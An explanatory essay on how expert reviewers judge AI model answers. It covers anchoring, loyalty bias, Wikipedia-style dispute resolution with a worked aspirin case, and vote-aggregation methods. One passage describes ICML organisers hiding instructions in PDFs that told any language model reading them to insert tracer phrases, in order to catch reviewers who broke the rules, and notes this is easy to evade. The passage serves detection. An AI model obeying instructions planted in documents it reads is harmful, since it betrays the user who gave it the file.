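Even a reviewer who knows more than the model may be influenced by reading its draft first. People who start from a given figure tend to adjust it too little, a bias known as anchoring. In a 1970s experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people watched a rigged wheel stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

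A model's draft can anchor reviewers by setting which points they consider. The lung specialist may correct the sentence about surgery and leave the rest, without noticing that the answer omits advice to seek urgent care. If she had written her own answer, she might have put that advice first.

Recchia's experiment can't isolate anchoring, because an answer that is right 75% of the time also provides useful information. A cleaner test would give the same question to three groups of experts, one with a correct draft, one with a wrong draft and one with no draft, and compare the answers they approve or write.

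One possible remedy is to have reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the draft. Recchia's participants all did this, and their confidence in wrong answers still rose, but without a comparison group nobody can tell whether it would have risen more otherwise. The remedy may work better for a specialist, who has an informed opinion to commit to. She could write "drain, urgent" before opening the model's answer, and comparing that note with her review could then show whether she had changed her mind or forgotten a point. Writing such notes takes time, so a platform might require them only for answers that could cause serious harm.

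Showing reviewers the case for more than one answer may also help. In an earlier experiment by Recchia's team, 192 people each answered four questions with the help of an older chatbot. Those who only talked to it were right 69% of the time, compared with 73% for those who also read arguments it had written for both possible answers. The chatbot alone was right 75% of the time. The arguments may have helped a little, but they didn't make people more accurate than the chatbot.

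### Loyalties and interests

Reviewers may also favour their own school of treatment, as in the dispute over whether to drain a small collapsed lung. They may favour their employer too. For example, an employee of one AI company may rate a rival's model too harshly.

Goldberg and colleagues measured self-interest among scientists by asking authors to rate the quality of the reviews their own papers received. On a 7-point scale, authors scored reviews that recommended rejection 1.4 points lower than reviews that recommended acceptance, after adjustment for the reviews' length and quality. This is a large gap, but this part of the study was not randomised, so other differences between the reviews may explain part of it.

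There is much less evidence about bias from loyalty to a country or an employer. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) cites controlled experiments that found favouritism towards highly ranked institutions, but language models wrote the reviews in those experiments. Human experts judging model answers may not show the same bias to the same degree.

A platform can hide the name of the company behind each model, as the arenas do. This does little to reduce bias from loyalty to a school of thought, because reviewers can still see which treatment the answer recommends. For conferences, *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) proposes releasing each review in stages, so that authors rate its quality before they can retaliate over its score.

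Reviewers can declare their interests. This doesn't change their verdicts, but it lets the operator send an answer about a drug to someone who doesn't advise the manufacturer, and check whether reviewers with a declared interest pass certain answers more often than their colleagues do.

A mixed panel turns the bias each school shares into noise, because opposing biases cancel out on average. Suppose each supporter of draining overrates answers that recommend it by one point, and each supporter of waiting underrates them by one point. A panel of five and five has no bias on average, while a panel with nine supporters of draining and one supporter of waiting overrates those answers by 0.8 points. Bridging applies the same idea by favouring verdicts shared by reviewers who usually disagree. Mixing schools can't remove a bias they all share, such as a preference for long answers.

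### Hurried reviewers and AI-written critiques

Reviewers who are short of time can approve answers too quickly. They can also give the job to a chatbot, as Mercor says some of its contractors did. The best figures on this use of chatbots come from scientific conferences, where many reviewers are authors who have to review in return for submitting a paper.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 submissions in 2026, up from 6,538 three years earlier. It assigned each reviewer of ordinary research papers to one of two rules. The strict rule banned language models, while the permissive rule allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the paper.

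To catch violations, the organisers hid instructions in the PDF files they sent out. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) explains that the instructions told any language model reading the file to include in its review two phrases that the organisers had drawn at random from a list of 170,000. If a reviewer pasted in the model's text, the phrases would appear in the review. The organisers found 795 such reviews by 506 people who had agreed to the strict rule, and rejected 497 papers submitted by some of these people.

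The trap caught only careless violators. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an anonymous follow-up survey in which 22.5% of reviewers under the strict rule said they had used a language model. Under the permissive rule, 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use. Reviewers often blamed their workload or uncertainty about what was allowed. The survey drew 1,486 voluntary responses and left out people the organisers had already caught, so the true rates could be higher or lower.

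The strict rule had some effect. Among reviewers the organisers assigned to a rule at random, an AI-text detector classed 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the strict rule and 35.4% under the permissive one. Such detectors make mistakes, particularly when a person writes a review and a model polishes it.

Kim and colleagues also found little sign that the rules changed reviewers' verdicts when they compared papers that the organisers had randomly switched to the strict rule with papers that stayed under the permissive one. Papers under the strict rule scored an average of 3.31 on a 6-point scale and 27.0% were accepted, compared with 3.32 and 26.5% under the permissive rule. Reviews under the permissive rule were about 7% longer. These results are reassuring about limited help with reading and writing. They are weaker evidence about handing over the judgement itself, because reviewers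 broke both rules and the experiment compared the rules rather than what reviewers did.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that at another conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the same detector classed over 21% of the 75,000 reviews in 2026 as machine-written. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) notes that this estimate comes from an industry report that was not peer reviewed. ICLR announced that it could reject the papers of people who posted poor machine-written reviews.

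The main danger for an expert feedback platform is a hidden bias that reviewers share. If ten reviewers consult the same chatbot, their agreement adds little, as in Goldman's calculation, and every verdict may reflect that chatbot's biases. If the chatbot is also the model under review, its output is being used to evaluate its own answers. A platform could plant hidden phrases in the answers it sends out to detect chatbot use, but Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this method is easy to evade once people know about it. Paying reviewers for enough time removes one reason to cheat, and the conference survey suggests that clearer rules would remove another.

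### Which remedies have been tested?

Randomising the order of answers is easy to do and easy to justify. If two answers are equally good but reviewers pick the one on the left 60% of the time, an answer that always appears on the left will win 60% of its comparisons. If the platform shuffles the order, each answer is equally likely to appear on the left, and the expected result is 50–50. Reviewers still favour the left, but this now produces noise that more votes can average out.

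The largest trial tested feedback to reviewers. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) built a system that read each new review at ICLR 2025 and sent the reviewer private suggestions about an hour later. It looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. One reviewer asked, "How is the performance on Llama?" The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

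The researchers randomly chose which reviews would get feedback. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received it and 9.4% of those in the control group. They adopted about 12,200 suggestions, by an automated count. Neither average scores nor the acceptance rate changed significantly; the acceptance rate was 32.3% with feedback and 30.8% without.

Two AI researchers then compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Zou and Thakkar, in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, summarise this as an improvement "in 89% of the cases". That is too broad, because the sample included only reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Revised reviews were also 80 words longer on average, and Goldberg and colleagues had shown that experts give padded reviews higher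 marks. But the padding in that study added nearly 500 words, so length is unlikely to explain the whole preference.

The trial shows that many experts improve their work when a machine prompts them. It doesn't show that feedback reduces bias, because nearly all of the suggestions were about vagueness. The table compares this trial with the evidence for the other remedies.

| Remedy | Where researchers or operators have tried it | Result |
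|---|---|---|
| Checking for specific errors before scoring | Model answers, with crowdworkers | Errors counted for more in the overall score |
| Reading arguments for both answers | Model answers, with lay judges | 73% accuracy, against 69% without them |
| Research suggestions written by the model | Model answers, with lay judges | No improvement |
| Judging before seeing the model's answer | Model answers, with lay judges | Unclear, because there was no comparison group |
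| Hiding models' names and shuffling the order | Model answers, in arenas | Sound in principle, but the arenas have no comparison group |
| Mixed panels | Standards for judging models, at Forum AI | Unclear, because there was no comparison group |
| A ban on AI help | Ordinary peer review | More human-written reviews, but many violations |
| Automated feedback to reviewers | Ordinary peer review | More revisions; effect on bias not measured |

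The case for hiding colleagues' verdicts and declaring interests rests mainly on the reasoning given earlier. A trial on model answers would be needed to show how much these measures help.

A platform could run such trials on its own reviewers. It could write two versions of an answer with identical facts, one confident and one cautious, and show each reviewer one of them at random. If 200 reviewers saw each version and passed the confident one 80% of the time and the cautious one 70% of the time, the bias would be about 10 percentage points, give or take 8. The platform could then tell reviewers the result, repeat the test with new answers, and see whether the gap had narrowed.

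## Could disputes be settled as on Wikipedia's talk pages?

When two reviewers still disagree after considering the same facts and checking their own work, a platform can record both verdicts, but someone must decide what the next user will read. Wikipedia's editors have faced this problem since 2001. They have to agree on one text for every reader, usually without knowing one another's real names, and have built a public process for doing so.

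### From a reverted edit to a committee

On English Wikipedia, a dispute about an article's content can go through these stages, though editors settle many disputes early:

1. One editor changes an article and another reverts the change, which means restoring the earlier version. Administrators can block anyone who reverts the same page more than three times in 24 hours. This limits what one person can do, but a group can keep a fight going. In 2008, 20 users made a run of 105 reverts to the biography of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, Turkey's first president.
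2. The editors discuss the change on the article's talk page, which anyone can read. They can also tag the article to warn readers that its accuracy or neutrality is in dispute. *I Beg to Differ* (2021) explains that Wikipedia keeps every edit in a permanent history, along with the editor's note on it. Editors who want a volunteer to mediate must first show that they have discussed the matter recently and at length.
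3. If talking fails, two editors can ask an uninvolved one for a third opinion. Larger groups can go to the dispute resolution noticeboard, where volunteers suggest compromises. By mid-2020 the noticeboard had received 2,520 cases, of which 237 ended in agreement and 149 in failure. Volunteers closed the other 85% without a result, in many cases because the editors hadn't tried other routes first.
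4. Any editor can open a request for comment, or RfC. She writes a neutral question on the talk page, and a program advertises it on public lists and to a random selection of volunteers. After about 30 days, an editor who took no part can read the discussion and write a closing summary that states the outcome.
5. The Arbitration Committee, a panel of 15 editors, makes binding rulings, but mainly on how people have behaved. In January 2025 it banned eight editors from articles about the Israeli–Palestinian conflict because of their conduct, not the content of their edits. Conduct and content can overlap, however. In a 2023 case about the history of Jews in Poland, the committee confirmed that manipulating sources counts as misconduct.

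Nobody at any stage has the job of ruling that a disputed claim is true.

### Consensus, sources and credentials

The editor who closes a request for comment (RfC) looks for consensus, which in practice means the position best supported by Wikipedia's policies and published sources, even if some participants still object. Because the closer doesn't simply count votes, she can decide in favour of three people who cite a recent medical guideline against a proposal, even if nine others write "I agree" under it.

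About half of Wikipedia's requests for comment include a poll. But *Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion* (Zhang, 2019) reports interviews with ten of the editors who most often close these discussions, and several of them gave less weight to votes without reasons. A practical reason for this is that one person can open several accounts, or recruit friends, to create the appearance of a majority.

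Discussion also lets early opinions influence later ones. Researchers found that the first opinion posted in a debate over whether to delete an article helps predict the result. This may be because the first person is often right, but others may also be following their lead.

Two policies largely determine which arguments count. The verifiability policy requires a reliable published source for any claim that someone is likely to challenge, so that readers can check it. The due weight policy requires an article to cover each view in proportion to its prominence in such sources, so a national guideline gets more space than one doctor's blog, which may get none. Neither policy gives formal weight to an editor's qualifications, so a cardiologist who writes from clinical experience needs a source just as a student does.

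Larry Sanger, who helped found Wikipedia, complained in a 2004 essay that experts had no authority over its articles. Experts who edited a controversial article had to defend their changes on the talk page against people who knew less, and Sanger thought those with little patience would stay away. He founded Citizendium to try to fix this.

The usual reply is that sourcing rules let readers check a claim without trusting anyone's credentials. Credentials are easy to fake on a site where most people use pseudonyms, as the editor Essjay showed by faking his. Anyone can open a cited source and see whether it supports the sentence. A cardiologist still has an advantage, because she knows which guideline is current and notices when someone quotes an old one.

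This reply works best when a source states the claim plainly, and less well when people disagree about what a dozen trials show overall, since a lay reader can't judge that by reading them. Skilled editors can also use the rules to favour their own side. Researchers who analysed 5,414 editor profiles found that editors who won disputes on contentious topics were more likely to cite policies and to control which references an article used.

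Sanger's complaint is strongest where expertise has no published source. For example, a lung specialist may think that an answer would frighten a patient into ignoring it. She would probably lose that argument on Wikipedia for lack of a citation, but an expert feedback platform recruits her partly for such judgements.

### Why a third of requests stall

Jane Im, Amy Zhang and two colleagues studied how often RfCs reach a decision. Im (2018), in *rfc.sql*, released the data, which cover 7,316 requests on English Wikipedia over seven years, from 2011 to 2017. The team could classify the outcome of 7,087:

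| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An uninvolved editor wrote a closing summary | 4,086 | 58% |
| Someone ended the request informally, for example because everyone agreed | 672 | 9% |
| Nobody closed it, and a program eventually removed the notice | 2,329 | 33% |

To find out why requests stall, the team read 40 that nobody had formally closed. In 14, participants complained about the person who opened the request, who had often asked a vague or slanted question. In four, they complained about bickering, which makes a discussion so long that newcomers and potential closers give up on it. Another four had answers so obvious that nobody needed a summary, which means the 33% somewhat overstates the failures. The team found no stated reason in the other 18.

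Six of the ten closers the team interviewed said they didn't know some subjects well enough to judge, and six said some discussions were too complicated to make sense of. One had closed a dispute between two large factions, and people held it against the closer when the closer later applied for a role on the site.

Closing is also a lot of work for a small group. An average request drew 34 comments from 12 people, and the largest drew 2,375 comments from 831. Only 759 people closed any requests in the seven years, and more than half of them closed just one. The busiest account closed 352. Requests that ended with a summary took 46 days on average, and more than a third of that time was spent waiting after the last comment.

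The team also trained a program to predict which requests would stall. It was right 75.3% of the time, a modest gain over the 67.2% from always guessing that a request would not stall. According to MIT CSAIL's *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*, the program could be about this accurate within a week of a request's start, early enough for editors to invite more people.

A platform that pays its reviewers could remove some of these causes. Its staff could write the question and assign someone to close the discussion by a set date. They would still need a closer who understands the subject.

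### One dispute: should a healthy 62-year-old start taking aspirin?

Suppose a 62-year-old man asks a model whether he should take aspirin every day. He has never had a heart attack or stroke, but his estimated chance of having one in the next ten years is 15%. Nothing in his history makes him unusually likely to bleed. The model tells him that at this level of risk, he should start a low daily dose.

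A family doctor on the platform rewrites the answer to advise against aspirin. A cardiologist reverts her change because she thinks aspirin is reasonable for some patients like him. They move to the talk page, where each has to produce a source.

The family doctor cites the US Preventive Services Task Force's *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022). The Task Force, an independent panel that advises on preventive care, recommends against starting aspirin at 60 or older to prevent a first heart attack or stroke, whatever the person's risk. For people aged 40 to 59 with a ten-year risk of at least 10%, it leaves the decision to the individual.

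The cardiologist cites the *2019 ACC/AHA Guideline on the Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease* (Arnett, 2019), from the American College of Cardiology (ACC) and the American Heart Association (AHA). It says aspirin "might be considered" for selected people aged 40 to 70 with higher heart risk and no increased risk of bleeding. *Eligibility of real-world patients for aspirin primary prevention trials in cardiovascular disease* (Holder, Morales and colleagues, 2026) presents this recommendation alongside the Task Force's. *Aspirin in Primary Prevention* lists it as class IIb, a weak recommendation, although the evidence behind it has the top grade, A. The guideline also calls for doctors and patients to discuss risk before the patient starts aspirin.

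A third physician reads both sources and points out that neither supports the model's answer, because "might be considered" is much weaker than "you should start". The two doctors therefore disagree only about whether aspirin is an option for this man at all. The third physician also asks where the man lives, because official guidance in Britain is not to offer aspirin routinely to people without heart disease.

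The doctors then open a request for comment. "How should the answer describe American guidance on starting aspirin at 62?" would be a better question than "Should the model stop giving dangerous advice?", which is slanted like those Im's team found in stalled requests.

The participants in the discussion try to work out why the two bodies differ. Both probably had the main evidence, since three important trials appeared in 2018, before either document. In the trials that the Task Force reviewed, low-dose aspirin reduced the odds of a non-fatal heart attack and of the most common kind of stroke by about 12% each. It raised the odds of major bleeding in the stomach or gut by 58% and of bleeding inside the skull by 31%. It had no clear effect on deaths. Serious bleeding becomes more common with age, so the same percentage increase does more harm at 62 than at 45.

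The Task Force also commissioned a computer model of what happens to people who start aspirin at different ages. The table gives its estimates for those who start between 60 and 69. A quality-adjusted life-year counts a year in poor health as less than a full year, so preventing a disabling stroke adds to the total even if the person doesn't live longer.

| Ten-year risk | Men: quality-adjusted life-years per 1,000 | Men: life-years per 1,000 | Women: quality-adjusted life-years per 1,000 | Women: life-years per 1,000 |
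|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +7.0 | −3.0 | +2.3 | −13.5 |
| 15% | +8.3 | −2.2 | +11.6 | −7.2 |
| 20% | +16.3 | +4.9 | +19.1 | −1.6 |

For men with a 15% risk, aspirin adds 8.3 quality-adjusted years per 1,000 people, or about three days each. It shortens their lives by less than a day on average, with a margin of error that includes zero. Because the benefits and harms are so close, whether aspirin seems worthwhile depends on the patient's risk, their sex and how much weight they give to avoiding a stroke compared with avoiding a bleed. The Task Force concluded that starting aspirin at 60 or over has no net benefit and made one rule for the whole age group. The ACC and AHA let doctors select patients who might benefit.

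One of the other participants cites *Aspirin in Primary Prevention of CVD*, a review that supports aspirin for selected patients over 60 at very high risk. Another replies that Holder and colleagues found that the trials often excluded people at high risk of bleeding or of dying from other causes, so many of the trials may make aspirin look better than it is. A third asks whether the 2019 guideline is out of date. NEJM Clinician's *An overview of Antiplatelet Therapy in the Management of Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease* summarises a 2026 statement from the ACC, which describes aspirin's net benefit as limited but still includes a recommendation for people aged 40 to 70. The newer statement therefore leaves the disagreement about 62-year-olds unresolved.

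The closer applies due weight. She gives each of the two American bodies a sentence and leaves out the review, because its argument is much the same as that of the ACC and AHA and it has less standing. She presents one position as stronger, since it is a recommendation against and the other is only a weak "might". The Arbitration Committee would get involved only if someone had misbehaved, for example by misquoting a guideline or posting from two accounts.

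The record of the dispute might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Should a 62-year-old with a 15% ten-year risk, no previous heart attack or stroke and no raised risk of bleeding start daily aspirin? |
| Sources | US Preventive Services Task Force, 2022; ACC/AHA guideline, 2019; ACC statement, 2026 |
| Common ground | Neither side recommends aspirin for everyone like him |
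| Reason for the split | Benefit and harm nearly cancel out at this age. The Task Force applies one rule from 60 upwards, while the ACC and AHA let doctors select patients up to 70 |
| Decision | Remove "you should start" and state both positions |
| Reopen when | Either side changes its advice, or doctors change how they calculate risk |

The agreed wording could be: "American experts disagree about starting aspirin at your age to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. The US Preventive Services Task Force advises against it for people aged 60 or over. The American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association say it might suit some people up to 70 who have a higher heart risk and a low risk of bleeding. None of them advises it for everyone, so it's best to talk to your doctor before starting."

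The last entry in the table covers the risk calculation because the 15% depends on which calculator is used. The Task Force's advice refers to a set of equations from 2013. The ACC and AHA have now adopted a different calculator, PREVENT, according to NEJM Clinician's overview of the 2026 American cholesterol guideline. PREVENT may give the same man a different figure.

### A model has no single text to correct

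On Wikipedia, the closer's wording goes into the article, where every later reader sees it. If it turns out to be wrong, any editor can restore the old version. A language model writes a new answer for each user, so the next user may never see the text the doctors agreed on.

The developer could train the model on the agreed answer, but might not get the intended change. The correction may fail to spread, so that the model gives the new answer to this question and the old one to a woman of 64 who asks about "baby aspirin". It may also spread too far. The advice is only about starting aspirin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke, and doctors widely accept aspirin for people who have already had one. If training taught the model to be wary of aspirin in general, it could discourage people who need it. The platform would have to test the retrained model on neighbouring questions:

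| Who asks | What a good answer would do |
|---|---|
| A healthy woman of 64 with raised risk, about "baby aspirin" | Give both positions, as for the man of 62 |
| A healthy man of 52 with a 12% risk | Explain that the benefit is small and the choice is his, with his doctor |
| A man of 62 who once had a bleeding ulcer | Advise against starting, since neither side supports it |
| A man of 62 who had a heart attack last year | Say that the advice about first heart attacks doesn't apply to him |
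| A woman of 66 who has taken aspirin since she was 55 | Tell her not to stop without asking her doctor, because continuing is a different decision from starting |

A Wikipedia article doesn't need a test like this, because changing one sentence leaves the others as they were. A change to a model is also harder to reverse, because a developer who goes back to an earlier version loses everything else the model has learned since.

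Reviewers could try to agree on a general rule rather than on the wording of one answer. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a process in which people who disagree about a case compare their verdicts, explain their criteria and then write a guideline for resolving similar disagreements. The two doctors might agree that when major medical bodies differ about a preventive drug, the model should name each position with its date and not present either as settled. The rule would also help with questions about other drugs, though someone would have to check that the model applied it correctly.

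### Too many disputes and too few closers

Wikipedia's editors opened about 87 requests for comment a month in the years that Im's team studied. A busy platform could produce far more disagreements. Doximity's physicians contributed over 50,000 reviews to PeerCheck in about six months. If those reviews had come in pairs, and the pairs had split as often as the physicians in HealthBench did, the result would have been about 5,600 disputes:

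25,000 pairs × 0.225 = 5,625

At Wikipedia's rate, opening that many requests would take more than five years. A platform would therefore have to reserve full discussions for questions that many users ask, or where a wrong answer could do serious harm. It could resolve many of the others by supplying a missing fact or asking a third reviewer. It could also group similar disputes, so that one discussion about starting aspirin covered hundreds of conversations. Users can't wait 46 days for an answer, so the platform would need something like Wikipedia's dispute tag to show that reviewers disagree while a discussion is open.

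Choosing closers is harder for a platform than for Wikipedia, where any editor can volunteer. In the aspirin case, a cardiologist who helped write the ACC's guideline would know the evidence but have a position to defend. An employee of the AI company might prefer whichever wording carries less legal risk. A physician or pharmacist from another institution, with no published position on aspirin, would be a better choice. Paying closers would help with the workload, and rotating the job among several people might reduce the personal resentment that some Wikipedia closers try to avoid.

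Participants should also be able to appeal. A list of Wikipedia reviews of contested closures contains 80 cases from 2011 to mid-2017. The original decision stood in 40% of them and was changed or withdrawn in 25%. These figures suggest that appeals are worthwhile, though they don't measure how often closers are wrong, since people usually contest only the closures they dislike.

Reviewers would also have less power than Wikipedia editors. Any editor can carry out the decision once an RfC closes, but only the developer can retrain a commercial model, so the reviewers' decision remains a suggestion unless the company has promised to act on it.

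### What a public record would still add

Even if reviewers can't edit the model, they can edit a public record of the dispute. A service that uses retrieval could include this record among its documents, so later answers would reflect any correction. Restoring the old version of the record would undo the correction. This would preserve much of what makes Wikipedia's method work, though a model can still misstate a document it has been given.

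The record would also let outsiders check the decision, which a list of approving physicians would not. A reader of the aspirin record can see the objection, open both guidelines and judge whether the summary is fair. A new reviewer can start from the sources others have found, without having to repeat the argument.

Dates also matter because advice changes. Between 2016 and 2022, the Task Force left the decision about aspirin to individuals aged 60 to 69 with a ten-year risk of at least 10%. A record closed in 2020 would have shown that the two American positions were close. After the Task Force changed its advice in April 2022, readers could have seen which sentence in that record was out of date. A reviewer who found only three unexplained passes from 2020 would have had to guess what they were based on.

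## How can several verdicts on one answer be combined?

Reviewers can discuss only a small share of their disputes at length. For the rest, a platform needs a rule that turns several verdicts into one result. The simplest rule counts votes, and more complex ones estimate whose votes deserve more weight. Each rule relies on an assumption about reviewers' mistakes and can give badly wrong results when that assumption is false.

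### Majority vote

A platform that uses majority vote accepts whichever verdict most reviewers gave. The usual justification is Condorcet's jury theorem, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If each reviewer is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a panel's majority is more reliable than a single reviewer, and larger panels are more reliable still. Suppose each of three reviewers judges 80% of answers correctly. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

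0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

With five reviewers the figure rises to 94%. But *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that the theorem's assumptions, which also include equal competence, rarely hold in practice.

As with a shared bias, adding reviewers makes the majority verdict less accurate when most reviewers would get the question wrong. If each reviewer is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 35% of the time, and a majority vote of five is right 32% of the time.

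Shared errors do less damage, but they limit what a larger panel can achieve. Suppose that on half of all questions, every reviewer repeats the same textbook's answer, which is right 80% of the time. On the other half, they judge independently with the same 80% accuracy. The majority verdict of three reviewers will then be right about 85% of the time, compared with 90% if they always judged independently, and no panel, however large, can exceed 90%.

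### Weighting reviewers by reliability

Majority vote also ignores differences in skill. Suppose a reviewer who is right 90% of the time says that an answer is wrong, while two who are right 60% of the time say that it is right. If the answer was as likely to be right as wrong beforehand, and the three judged independently, the odds that it is right are:

(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.6 / 0.4)² = 0.25

Odds of 0.25 are a probability of 20%, so the combined verdict goes against the majority. It would take six weaker reviewers to outweigh the strong one.

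This calculation needs each reviewer's reliability, which a platform can measure with hidden test items if it has enough gold labels. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate reliability from the verdicts alone. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used their method to label video clips for boredom and engagement, sets out the steps:

1. Estimate the most likely correct label for each item from everyone's verdicts.
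2. Treat those labels as correct and work out each reviewer's error rate.
3. Estimate the labels again, giving more weight to reviewers with lower error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Suppose three reviewers judge the same 100 answers, half of which are right. They all agree on 60. Reviewer A disagrees with the other two on 5, reviewer B on 10 and reviewer C on 25. If we treat the majority verdict as correct, A is right on 95 answers, B on 90 and C on 75. The table shows the results when the platform repeats the calculation, assuming that each reviewer is as good at recognising right answers as wrong ones.

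| Stage | A's reliability | B's reliability | C's reliability | Chance that A is right when B and C both disagree with her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority taken as correct | 95% | 90% | 75% | 41% |
| Second estimate | 95% | 89% | 72% | 49% |
| Third estimate | 96% | 88% | 71% | 53% |
| Final estimate | 98% | 86% | 71% | 79% |

B and C disagree on 35 answers, while A disagrees with B on only 15 and with C on 30. The best explanation for this pattern is that A is nearly always right and the other two make separate mistakes. A's verdict therefore ends up prevailing on the five answers where B and C outvoted her.

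The full method estimates separate error rates for good and bad answers, so it can account for a reviewer's strictness. Suppose a strict reviewer fails 95% of bad answers but also 40% of good ones. A pass from her is 12 times as likely for a good answer as for a bad one (0.60/0.05). A fail is only 2.4 times as likely for a bad answer as for a good one (0.95/0.40), so her passes should carry more weight than her fails.

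*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that the method's error rate becomes exponentially small when its assumptions hold, though a comparison with majority voting found pitfalls as well as advantages. In practice, the method needs plenty of overlapping verdicts. If the same two reviewers judge everything and agree on 85% of answers, there is no way to tell from their verdicts whether one is perfect and the other is right 85% of the time, or both are right about 92% of the time.

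### When reviewers share a school

Dawid and Skene's method also assumes that reviewers' errors are independent given the correct label. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the method to combine the labels of two language models. Under this assumption, it multiplies the probabilities of the two labels to get the probability of the pair. As in Goldman's calculation, multiplying overstates the evidence when reviewers share a mistake.

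Suppose the 90% reviewer again calls an answer wrong, and ten reviewers from one school, each right 60% of the time, call it right. If the ten judge independently, the odds that the answer is right are (0.1/0.9) × 1.5¹⁰, or about 6.4, which is a probability of 86%. If all ten repeat what their school teaches, their verdicts count as one, and the odds are (0.1/0.9) × 1.5, a probability of 14%.

Estimating reliability from the verdicts makes this worse. Suppose reviewer A is independent and right 90% of the time, while B and C belong to one school, always agree, and are right 60% of the time. A will agree with them on 58% of answers (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). If errors were independent, B and C could agree every time only if both were always right, and A would then be right 58% of the time. The method therefore estimates reliability at 100% for B and C and 58% for A, the most accurate of the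 three.

Some gold labels can help prevent this. The GitHub study started its calculation from 400 labels by human annotators. A platform that knows which school each reviewer belongs to could also reduce the weight of large groups. *Community by Design* (2025) describes voting systems based on Lionel Penrose's 1946 idea, in which a group's weight grows with the square root of its size because its members' errors are correlated. The ten reviewers would then count as about 3.2, and the probability that the answer is right would fall from 86% to 29%. This is still too high if they are repeating one opinion, but it is much closer to the correct probability.

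### Cooke's classical model

When several experts estimate something that nobody has measured yet, risk analysts often combine their estimates using Roger Cooke's classical model. It weights experts by their performance on questions whose answers the analyst already knows.

Each expert gives three figures for every question. The true value should have a 5% chance of falling below the lowest figure, a 50% chance of falling below the middle one and a 95% chance of falling below the highest. For example, a lung specialist might answer 5, 12 and 30 when asked what percentage of patients will need a second drain. The experts do this for the questions of interest and for a set of calibration questions from their field.

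The analyst then checks where the true values fell. If a well-calibrated expert answers 20 calibration questions, about one true value should fall below her lowest figure, nine between her lowest and middle figures, nine between her middle and highest figures, and one above her highest. The calibration score is a p-value, the probability that an expert whose stated probabilities were accurate would do at least this badly by chance.

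| Expert | Below the lowest figure | Lowest to middle | Middle to highest | Above the highest figure | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Slightly overconfident | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Badly overconfident | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also measures how narrow the ranges are, which Cooke calls informativeness. An expert's weight is her calibration score times her informativeness score, or zero if her calibration falls below a cut-off. The slightly overconfident expert could get more weight than the first if her informativeness score were twice as high. The third would need a score thousands of times higher, so in practice narrow ranges can't make up for bad calibration.

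Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, reviewed 33 applications of the classical model between 2006 and March 2015 and reported that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, they found that performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of the same 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) found that, for single best guesses, using the median of a combined distribution instead of averaging the experts' medians improved predictions by 29% with equal weights and by 58% with performance weights.

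The main criticism of the result from the 33 studies is that it comes from the same calibration questions that set the weights. A fairer test would use the questions the experts were hired to answer, but the true answers seldom become known. Researchers therefore set the weights on some calibration questions and test them on the others, though nobody has established the best way to split the questions. In a study of whether Asian carp would establish themselves in Lake Erie, performance weights did somewhat worse on held-out questions than on the questions used to set them, but still better than equal weights. Cooke took part in all the evaluations cited here, so more independent tests would be useful.

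The scores can also give nearly all the weight to one or two experts based on a few questions. In the table, an expert's score falls from 1.00 to 0.62 when two true values move from inside her ranges to outside them.

To use this model, a feedback platform would need reviewers to state their confidence. A physician who says she is 90% sure of each of 100 verdicts should be right on about 90 of them. The platform would also need calibration questions that resemble the answers under review, because someone who estimates survival rates well may still be poor at judging whether advice will frighten a patient.

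### Delphi: anonymous rounds

A formula can only combine what reviewers have recorded, so it can't help when each knows only half of what matters. Suppose an answer recommends a painkiller. One physician knows that the drug is dangerous with blood thinners but misses that the patient takes one. Another notices the blood thinner but doesn't know about the danger. Both approve the answer, so any rule that uses only their verdicts will approve it too.

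The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets experts share such information without meeting. Each expert first answers alone and gives reasons. A coordinator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts may revise their answers. After two or three rounds, or when the answers stop changing much, the coordinator reports the median or the share who agree.

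Anonymity makes it harder for reviewers to defer to a senior colleague. Having each reviewer answer alone first keeps early opinions from swaying later ones, which may happen in Wikipedia's deletion debates.

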